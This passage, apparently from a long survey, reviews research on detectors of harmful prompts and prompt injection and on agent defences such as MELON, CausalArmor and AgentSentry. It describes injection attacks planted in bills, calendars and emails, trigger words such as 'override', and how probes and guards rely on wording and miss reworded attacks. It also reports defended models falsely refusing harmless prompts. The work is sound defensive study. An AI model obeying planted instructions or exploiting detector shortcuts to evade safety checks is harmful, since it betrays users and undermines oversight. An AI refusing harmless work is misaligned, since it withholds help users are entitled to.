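A smaller test covered o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were designed to reason at greater length. They interpreted most of the altered functions correctly, but one alteration, to a common method for computing powers, reduced their accuracy from 100% to an average of 13%, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 20%. This is a single example, and the models are now out of date, so it shows that longer reasoning was not a complete remedy in 2025 but is weak evidence about current systems. In the September 2026 comparison, which is somewhat newer and covers a related task, opus-4.8 gave the same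 verdict on the vulnerable and patched versions in 80% of pairs.

### What running the code can settle

Running the vowel function on "u" answers the question in a fraction of a second, because the computer follows the list as written. Bernstein and colleagues used execution to get the correct answers in their experiment, but they assumed that the reviewer under attack never runs any code.

They give practical reasons for this assumption. Running code requires a suitable environment, valid inputs and often extra code to reach the part being examined, and unknown code may be unsafe to run. Reviewers that process large amounts of code use language models because the models are fast and easy to set up. Symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead to each part of a program, avoids the need to choose inputs, but it requires a great deal of computation for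 large programs.

The assumption is reasonable for a fragment of a large C project, which may not compile on its own, but less convincing for the short, self-contained functions in the experiment. Bernstein and colleagues object that running code to check every decision would bring back the overhead that language models are meant to avoid. A reviewer could reduce that overhead by running only the small functions on which its conclusion depends. That would have exposed the missing "u" if someone had tested that letter.

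An ordinary run checks only the inputs that somebody tries. The altered vowel function gives the right answer for 51 of the 52 upper- and lowercase letters, so a tester who tries 20 letters at random has a (51/52)²⁰, or about 68%, chance of never trying the lowercase u. Here the tester can try all 52. But if a function fails on only one of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit number, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the failure. An attacker who controls the code can choose how rare the failure is, and can also make the code behave differently under test, as malware does in a sandbox.

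Execution also can't show what a program is supposed to do. This matters little for some vulnerabilities, such as reading past the end of a block of memory, because a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program for such errors, can report them directly. If an input triggers the error in the old version but not in the patched one, that is good evidence that the patch fixed it. Of the 5,705 pairs in Cichoń and Dmitruk's own collection, 1,541 have this kind of evidence, while the labels of the rest depend on the project's record of security patches. A missing permission check, however, may cause no error, and a tester can recognise it only with a rule for who should have access.

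A tester who calls a function directly can pass it values that no real caller would supply, and may then report a crash that no attacker could cause. The test has to start where an attacker's input enters the program, so it needs much more of the program than the single function that most of these detectors receive.

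## 2025 onward: prompt detectors tested with the wording held fixed

Many companies place a detector in front of a language model to block harmful prompts. Like a code detector that receives one function, a prompt detector usually judges text without seeing what a larger system will do with it. In 2025 researchers began to test prompt detectors by changing what a prompt asks for while keeping its wording almost the same.

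These detectors look for several kinds of prompt. A plainly harmful request asks openly for dangerous help. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that developers trained the model to refuse, for example by presenting the request as role play. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Attackers often hide injections in emails or web pages that an AI agent (a model that can use software tools) will read for its user.

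A careful reader can usually tell whether a request is harmful, but whether an instruction is an injection also depends on who wrote it. "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is an ordinary request if the user writes it and an injection if it arrives in a stranger's email. A detector that receives the sentence without its source gets the same input in both cases, so it must misclassify one of them.

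### Why near-perfect scores seemed convincing

Many recent prompt detectors are activation probes, the kind of classifier that Cichoń and Dmitruk used to score pairs of code. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or the activations. Developers train the probe on these numbers without changing the model. In a typical design, the probe computes f(h(p)), where h(p) is the last layer's hidden state at the final token of prompt p, and f can be as simple as a weighted sum with a cut-off. The final token's state can carry information about the whole prompt because it depends on all the tokens before it. Probes add little computation, because the model computes h(p) anyway.

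A model that can explain why a request is dangerous must represent something about its meaning in its hidden states, so it was reasonable to expect a probe trained on those states to detect harm and not just wording. Several research groups had plotted hidden states and found that harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and probes classified new prompts almost perfectly. However, the harmful and harmless prompts usually came from different collections, and differences in phrasing between the collections would produce the same clusters and scores.

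In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) first repeated the usual test. They combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts, trained a probe on 80% of the mixture and tested it on the rest. The probe's accuracy was above 98% for every combination of collections and models.

They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words or short phrases occur in each class. The classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, most of them above 95%. This shows that a detector can pass the usual test with little more than word counts, though it doesn't prove that the probes relied on words.

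The probes did much worse on unfamiliar collections. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench and harmless ones from Dolly. The probes accepted 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts but caught only 0% to 31% of the HarmBench prompts and 0.4% to 43% of the AdvBench prompts. Using larger models did not consistently improve the results. On HarmBench, one probe caught 29% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

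### Removing the harm and keeping the form

Unfamiliar collections differ from the training data in many ways, including topic, length and style. To isolate the effect of wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts so that they became harmless but kept their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Like a security patch, this edit changes the label from harmful to harmless.

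Every rewritten prompt should be classified as harmless. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and flagged the rest. In the caption of the results table, the researchers write that the probes maintained high accuracy on these prompts. That contradicts both the numbers in the table and the article's text, where they report a drop of 60 to 90 percentage points.

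GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, changing their sentence structure but not their meaning. The table gives accuracy in percent for the probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Collection | Original test | Harm removed | Harm removed, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
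| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The last two columns should contain requests with the same meaning, but the probes classified most of them differently, so form was a strong cue. However, the paraphrase may have changed more than the form. The instructions for the first rewrite called for replacements that resembled the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the results were odd English. A paraphrase would tend to make them fluent again, which may explain part of the recovery.

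Individual words also affected the probes. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contain alarming words.

Other designs had the same problem. Logistic regression and a small neural network both scored 99% on familiar data but fell to about 23% to 30% on the rewritten prompts. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98% on familiar data, which suggests that a detector can pass the usual test with little information about meaning. Results were similar for models with and without safety training.

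Wang and colleagues argue that the models do represent harmfulness but the probes fail to use it. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on two harmful and two harmless collections, so they could classify collections on which the probes had failed. However, the researchers did not ask the models about the rewritten prompts, so the direct answers might also depend partly on form.

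The hidden states of a harmful prompt and its harmless rewrite are close but not identical. The impossibility result for inputs with identical features therefore doesn't apply, and a probe trained differently might separate them.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

A meaning-removed rewrite tests one suspected shortcut at a time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses a broader test that doesn't require guessing the shortcut. It combines 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in total, and measures performance in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits every dataset between training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

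The metric is AUC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For the Llama model, the share of pairs in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results for single datasets vary far more. The Llama probe detected 99% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset without having trained on it, but only 43% of HarmBench. The probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent injections.

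In cross-validation, a classifier can easily learn to recognise where a prompt came from instead of whether it is harmful. Six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so recognising one of these datasets reveals the label. A classifier that Fomin trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a simple baseline. On five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was absent from training, so single-label datasets are not the whole explanation.

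The drop in AUC may have causes other than reliance on shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset can also remove a type of attack, so a probe may fail because the attack is new to it. The AUC also pools scores from many probes, each trained without a different dataset. If their scales differ, a harmful prompt scored by one probe may rank below a harmless prompt scored by another, even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The low detection rate on HarmBench doesn't depend on pooling, so inconsistent scales can't explain every failure.

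### Which features depend on one dataset

Fomin looked for shortcuts directly with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The Llama autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token. These features are often easier to interpret than the hidden state's raw values. Fomin trained a probe on the features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on any one dataset.

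Let w be a feature's weight when the probe trains on everything, and w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's coefficient retention is

r = minᵢ w⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. The weight is 1.8 without one dataset, 1.5 without another, and 0.06 without a third. Its retention, r, is the lowest ratio of these weights to the full weight, 0.06/2.0, or 0.03. The feature looks like strong evidence of harm in the full data, but nearly all of its weight depends on the third dataset. Fomin found a feature with 3% retention when he left out a dataset called jayavibhav. A negative r means that the weight changes sign, so a feature that counted as evidence of harm now counts as evidence of harmlessness.

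He classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts for Llama (28%), and 22 of 50 were for Gemma (44%). These shares depend on the chosen threshold. For Llama, the share would be 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only that difference would have kept them.

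Removing all 14 shortcuts from the probe changed AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, apparently because other features carried similar information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the two tests. Retention shows which features depend on a particular dataset, but a probe can perform just as badly without them.

He also tried seven standard remedies for models that depend too much on the source of their training data. The table gives the change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in percentage points. The last remedy used Gemma and the others used Llama.

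| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Penalise the network if a second classifier can name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the hidden state that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight examples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
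| Set 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify a dataset, also failed. It raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of injected emails but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify a dataset must also contain information that helps detect harm. Fomin concludes that the two kinds of information partly overlap, which makes it difficult to delete one and keep the other. He did not search exhaustively for the best settings, so a better version of one of these remedies might still help.

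Asking a model directly is not a dependable substitute for a probe. Llama-3.1-8B detected 86% of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with Fomin's standard question, but had scored above 99% with the question Wang and colleagues used. With the standard question, it detected only 7% of injections hidden in emails, code and other documents. On a smaller sample, changing the question raised detection of such injections from 11% to 93%, but the question with the highest detection rate also flagged 19% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.4% for the standard one.

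### Position, trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Some defences against prompt injection retrain the language model to ignore or refuse injected instructions. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama 3 and Mistral models. They also tested five separate guard models, which classify a prompt before the main model receives it. All the test prompts were harmless, so every refusal was an error.

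Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, after the text the user wanted the model to process. The researchers put two ordinary exam questions in one prompt to test whether position had become a cue. The table gives the share of questions each model refused on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no added defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
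| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no added defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This is strong evidence that position matters, since both questions come from the same exam and the undefended models rarely refused either. Ignoring the second question is an error only if the user wrote both. If it had arrived inside a document, ignoring it would have been correct, whatever it asked.

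The test of trigger words used 113 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks, such as "override". The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each guard model flagged. The last column covers the same 113 prompts after the researchers removed the trigger words.

| Guard model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
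| Lakera Guard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

Li and colleagues state in their abstract that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%. The figure appears to come from Lakera Guard, whose rate is 49 points higher in the second column than in the first. But those columns cover different prompts, and each trigger prompt contains several trigger words. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because only the trigger words differ. There, the words add about 11 points for Lakera Guard and 30 for ProtectAI, the largest effect among the five detectors. The retrained models reacted less, refusing at most 12 points more of the trigger prompts than the same models without a defence, and Mistral with SecAlign refused none of them.

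The evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker. The researchers compared average accuracy on three exams whose subjects differ from the defences' training data. Llama's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. The article gives the second drop as 3.1 points, but the two averages differ by 9.2. None of the average drops reaches 20 points, although the abstract mentions drops of up to 40%. Five of the six averages also equal those from the prompts with two questions. The lower accuracy may therefore be largely the position effect again, and the comparison does not separate the effect of an unfamiliar topic from a general loss of ability.

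### Harmless prompts about security

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), published in September, measured how often detectors block legitimate questions about security, as well as how well they detect attacks. Shire and Kim trained three kinds of detector: a classifier based on words and word pairs, and two neural networks, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They then collected 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or resemble injections. Of these, 872 came from public collections and 600 were written for the test. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on all but one.

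Shire and Kim wanted a detector to have an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary test data and to flag at most 10% of the difficult harmless prompts from public collections. They tried cut-offs from 0 to 1 in small steps, with five training runs for each kind of detector, and found none that met both targets. At the most favourable settings, DeBERTa still flagged an average of 23% of those harmless prompts, the word-based classifier 24% and DistilBERT 28%.

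One detector scored an F1 above 0.98 on an ordinary test but flagged about a third of the deliberately hard, harmless prompts from public collections. Its false-alarm rate should be lower in normal use, where prompts are easier.

Adding difficult harmless prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the test, but many remained on those from public collections. Adding more training prompts of the same kind did not eliminate this difference. A developer who wrote both the extra training prompts and the test prompts could easily conclude that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not test whether extra training data similar to the public prompts would work better.

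They attribute most of the false alarms to sentence structures that resemble an injection, with a smaller effect from where a prompt came from. How the training data was built may help explain the smaller effect. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless prompt in the main collection, while about half of the attacks came from public datasets. If those attacks kept their original wording, a detector could have learned to treat text not rewritten by GPT-4o-mini as a sign of attack.

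### Training on harmful and harmless twins

If a probe or guard relies on vocabulary because vocabulary predicts harm in its training data, a developer can try to remove that correlation. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report that the company Astroware AI released in July, describes guard models trained on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. The method works as follows:

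1. The developers write policies that describe forbidden requests and the legitimate requests closest to them, and divide these into 2,940 narrow subcategories.
2. For each harmful subcategory, they list the words it shares with legitimate requests. For arson, the list includes "accelerant" and "ignition point", which also occur in questions about fire investigation.
3. A language model writes a harmful prompt and its harmless twin in the same call, imitating the length and tone of a real prompt.
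4. Automatic checks filter the results, and the developers add ordinary harmless prompts and translations.

The final collection has about 1.26 million prompts. Roughly 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden request, and 17% are ordinary. Each of the 46 languages has both harmful and harmless prompts, so that language doesn't reveal the label. The same model writes both prompts in a pair, so its style shouldn't reveal the label either. This is an advantage over the code pairs in which GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the vulnerable functions.

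The smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, flagging 4.3% of harmless prompts and missing 9.5% of harmful ones. The 4-billion-parameter version reached 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the smaller model did better on average than every other open guard in the comparison, including some with up to 27 billion parameters. The developers also say that most of the apparent misses they reviewed were labelling errors in the benchmarks.

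These results come from the developers' own testing, which differed in kind from the tests that revealed the earlier probes' weaknesses. The generator imitated the style of real prompts, some of which came from the training portions of benchmarks. The developers excluded the test portions, but the guard may still have learned the style of those benchmarks, which leave-one-dataset-out testing is meant to prevent. A high average F1 also doesn't show how often the guard classifies both twins correctly. A score for complete pairs, like the one researchers use for vulnerable and patched code, would measure that directly.

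Twins could also introduce a new cue, because the harmless versions often have an educational, journalistic or defensive purpose that an attacker can claim. The developers anticipated this and added false claims of authority and fictional settings to harmful prompts. Whether that is enough depends on how the guard handles claims missing from its training data.

### Asking the model to classify before the probe reads it

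In *Prompted to Discriminate* (October 2026), David and Fomin tried to improve what the probe reads rather than its training examples. After the user's message, they add a short instruction asking the model to start its response by saying whether the input is malicious or benign. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this instruction. The system then deletes the instruction from the model's working memory, so the user's answer doesn't change. This adds little computation because the model doesn't process the user's message again.

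They tested different instructions on 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time. The table gives the average change in AUC across the nine datasets with harmful prompts, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
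| A request to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model to classify a prompt as malicious or benign improved the probe's results in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains tended to come where the original probe was weakest. Llama's AUC on HarmBench, for example, rose from 81 to 91. Probes that combine hidden states from many positions also improved in most tests. Qwen gained little, partly because its probe was already close to perfect.

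The labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" for Llama and Gemma, although they carry no information about harm. This rules out the instruction's vocabulary as the reason for the improvement, but it also makes it hard to say what the probe detects. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness, and they acknowledge that their added instruction is itself the kind of pattern that misled earlier probes.

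Their probes therefore improved on a test that had exposed weaknesses in earlier ones. The test compares each dataset of harmful prompts with the same pool of harmless prompts, so it does not hold wording fixed, and the two groups can still differ in style. Testing the probes on harmful prompts rewritten to remove the harm but keep the form would show whether the added instruction makes a probe less dependent on form.

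### False alarms and successful attacks

Most of these experiments show that detectors flag harmless text because of its wording, which does not prove that an attacker can escape detection by rewording a harmful prompt. For example, a detector that flags any prompt that is harmful or contains a trigger word would raise a false alarm on every harmless prompt with a trigger word, yet it would miss no attacks. To show that an attacker can exploit a cue, a researcher has to remove the cue from harmful prompts, confirm that they are still harmful, and count how many the detector misses.

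In the paraphrase experiment, changing the form of a harmless request made the probes accept it. The same change might make them accept a harmful request, but Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the harmless versions.

Tests on unfamiliar data give more direct evidence of missed attacks. The probes that missed at least 69% of HarmBench did so without anyone trying to evade them. In Shire and Kim's tests, DistilBERT's detection rate fell to 43.5% on attacks in prompts about code, although it was nearly perfect in the other subject areas. An attacker who can submit many prompts might find such gaps by trial and error, but these experiments used fixed sets of attacks. Fomin states that leaving out a dataset does not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker, and Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector.

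Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to them. This result supports the concern about detectors in general, but it doesn't show that the attacks succeeded by exploiting position, trigger words or sentence form.

The harm from a prompt injection depends on what the agent does next, so reading a reworded injection may not be enough to confirm that it is still harmful. Some newer defences therefore replay the agent with part of its input changed and compare its actions.

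## 2025 onward: checking what makes an agent act

An AI agent acts through tool calls, each of which specifies a function, such as one that sends money, and its arguments, such as the recipient and the amount. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the model's context before the model chooses the next call. Many results contain text that strangers wrote, so an attacker can reach the agent by planting an instruction in an email or web page. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

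A text-based prompt detector looks for the planted instruction. Agents often ignore these instructions, so stopping the agent whenever a document contains one would interrupt many tasks that would have gone well, even if the detector were perfect. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed examining the agent's next action instead. If the agent would make the same tool call without the user's request, the call probably comes from a document. Later methods also test whether the agent would still make the call without the document.

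In causal-graph terms, both questions are about interventions on what the agent reads. But the true label is whether the user authorised the action, and neither question is exactly about that.

### MELON's second run

MELON checks each step of a task as follows:

1. Run the agent normally until it proposes a tool call, and hold that call back.
2. Combine all the tool results so far into one document, leaving out the user's request and the agent's earlier actions.
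3. Give the same model this document with a neutral task, which is to summarise the contents and follow any instructions in them. This is the masked run.
4. Store any tool calls that the masked run makes, along with those from earlier steps.
5. Compare the call from the normal run with every stored call. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, stop the agent.

The neutral task tells the model to obey planted instructions so that they show up in the masked run. If the document contains no instructions, the model should summarise it and make no calls.

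| | Harmless case | Attacked case |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Book this hotel if its rating is above 4 | Tell me the total on my December bill |
| Tool result | Reviews and a rating of 4.2 | The bill, with a planted instruction to send money to a stranger |
| Normal run proposes | Book the hotel | Send money to the stranger |
| Masked run proposes | Nothing | Send money to the stranger |
| Outcome | No match, so the booking goes ahead | Match, so MELON stops the agent |

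If the agent in the attacked case had ignored the planted instruction, only the masked run would have tried to send money, so there would be no match and the user would get the total. Storing earlier calls matters because the normal run may work on the user's task for several steps before it follows the planted instruction.

MELON compares only tool calls, because two runs can produce the same call with different explanations. When Zhu and colleagues compared the full responses instead, the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

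MELON was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 user tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. The attack figures below are averages over four kinds of attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MELON | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
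| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. The two runs can happen at the same time, so Zhu and colleagues expected little extra delay. But when other researchers later tested it, harmless tasks took more than twice as long.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. About 73% of them worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON can't catch these because it doesn't check replies.

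### False alarms and the "provable" claim

A masked agent, which sees tool results but not the user's request, may continue a pattern in those results. For example, if they list the user's appointments for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, it may look up Thursday. If the user asked about the whole week, the normal run will look up Thursday too, and the match will raise a false alarm. Continuing the pattern can also hide an attack if the masked agent does so instead of following the planted instruction.

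The neutral task and the combined document are meant to prevent this, and MELON also shows the model two short example conversations. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the user's request instead of replacing it, attack success on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 2.70%. The share of harmless tasks completed hardly changed, so the experiment shows that the neutral task reduces missed attacks but not that it reduces false alarms.

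MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of harmless tasks with GPT-4o. In every case the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. One user asked the agent to pay a December bill, which included instructions to transfer the money to a particular account. The masked agent read the same instructions and also tried to pay. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since the agent follows unverified instructions. Their argument is reasonable for a to-do list on a public page but weaker for a bill, since paying a bill normally means sending money to the account listed on it.

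The word "provable" in the article's full title refers to a version of MELON that uses n different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. Let θ be the alarm threshold, μ_B the expected score for a harmless action and μ_V the expected score for an attacked one. If μ_B < θ < μ_V, then

P(false alarm) ≤ e^(−2n(θ − μ_B)²) and P(missed attack) ≤ e^(−2n(μ_V − θ)²).

With μ_B = 0.3, θ = 0.5, μ_V = 0.7 and 100 neutral tasks, both bounds are e^(−8), or about 0.0003. (The article gives 0.00018.)

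The proof assumes the n scores are independent, but all the masked runs use the same model and the same document, so they are likely to fail together. It also assumes the expected scores are on the correct sides of the threshold, which is what an attacker would try to change. For the December bill, nearly every masked run that follows instructions would try to pay, so adding more runs would make the false alarm more certain. The main experiments used a single neutral task, and with n = 1 and the same scores, the bound is 0.92, which guarantees almost nothing.

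### Measuring the influence of each passage

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each part of the context contributes to an action. They check only privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing something, because these can do lasting harm. For a proposed action Y in context C, the influence of a part X is

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

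CausalArmor divides this by the number of tokens in Y. It flags an outside passage if the passage's influence exceeds the influence of the user's request minus a margin τ, which is zero by default.

Suppose an agent proposes a 20-token call to send money. The call's log-probability is −4 in the full context, −5 without the user's request and −24 without a certain email. Dividing each drop by the 20 tokens gives the request an influence of 0.05 and the email an influence of 1. The email has much more influence than the request, so CausalArmor flags the email.

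Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, estimates them. When CausalArmor flags a passage, another model removes the instructions from it and tries to keep its facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the passage, because the agent may already have accepted the planted instruction there. The agent then chooses its action again. Without the blanking step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

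Kim and colleagues prove a bound for a task with T steps and a set M of malicious actions:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × |M| × e^(−(β + γ)).

The first margin, β, measures how strongly the agent prefers the authorised action to any malicious one when the cleaned passages are absent. The second margin, γ, measures how much more the cleaned passages support the authorised action than a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.2%. If β + γ is 3, the bound is about 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

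Both margins are assumptions about what remains after cleaning. They may not hold if CausalArmor fails to flag the planted instruction or the cleaning model leaves it in. The bound therefore assumes that detection and cleaning succeed. Kim and colleagues also describe |M| as the number of malicious tools, although one tool can take many harmful arguments. If each harmful recipient counts as a separate action, |M| is much larger.

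The AgentDojo results below are for the benchmark's standard attack. Time is relative to an undefended agent on harmless tasks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CausalArmor | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, CausalArmor | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30× |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 2.3% | 0.0% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27× |
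| Gemini-3-Pro | 5.1% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22× |

In DoomArena, a second benchmark, an attacker model reads the conversation and adapts its planted text. CausalArmor reduced attack success against Gemini-3-Pro there from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

### Four replays in AgentSentry

MELON changes the user's request, and CausalArmor removes one part of the context at a time. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the request and the document in combination. Each time a tool returns outside content, it can replay the agent's next decision under four conditions without executing any of the proposed calls.

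| User's request | Document | What the replay reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | What the agent is about to do |
| Masked | Original | What the document tries to make it do |
| Masked | Cleaned | Whether cleaning removes that influence |
| Original | Cleaned | Whether the user's request still leads to the pending action |

Under the masked request, the model must say whether the document is meant to direct the agent and quote the passages that do so. Cleaning removes only those passages. The main alarm goes off only if cleaning the document makes the pending action disappear under the original request and makes the action that the document prompted disappear under the masked request.

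In one test, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch. The calendar contained a planted instruction to read the user's unread email and forward it to an attacker. The masked replay exposed the instruction at once, but the agent's next two actions were looking up a contact and creating the lunch event. The agent still proposed both when the calendar was cleaned, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose this with the cleaned calendar, so AgentSentry raised an alarm and the agent continued from the cleaned version.

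Two other rules cover slower attacks. One detects a document's growing influence over three steps, and the other detects an action that an earlier masked replay exposed.

With AgentSentry, none of 949 attacks on an expanded AgentDojo succeeded with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max. Without a defence, average success rates were 26% to 39%. At 95% confidence, the true success rate of similar attacks against AgentSentry could still be as high as 0.39%. The agents completed 72% to 82% of the users' tasks under attack, and AgentSentry intervened wrongly on 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. With Qwen3-Max, harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

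Much of the defense's usefulness comes from letting the agent continue after an alarm. In tests on office tasks, stopping the agent instead blocked the same attacks but cut the share of user tasks completed from 92% to 55%.

### Separate checks for tools and arguments

An attacker may want to change which tool the agent uses or only what it does with the tool. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles these cases separately. At each step, the agent also predicts which tools it might reasonably use next. It can still use other tools, but doing so triggers a closer check.

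When an agent proposes calling an unexpected tool, ActGuard searches earlier tool results for the five passages most relevant to the call. It masks each passage in turn and measures how the probabilities of the chosen tool and the most plausible tool on the list change. A passage is suspicious if masking it makes the chosen tool less likely relative to the expected one. Comparing the two tools helps distinguish an instruction that redirects the agent from information that makes every tool call more likely.

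If the tool was expected, ActGuard searches the earlier results for the source of the tool's arguments, such as a web address or an account number. In both cases a separate model, GPT-5-mini by default, decides whether the passages contain a planted instruction. ActGuard masks only the passages where this model finds one, and the agent tries again. The argument check therefore relies on a model's reading of the text, as a prompt detector does, and doesn't test what the agent would do without the passage.

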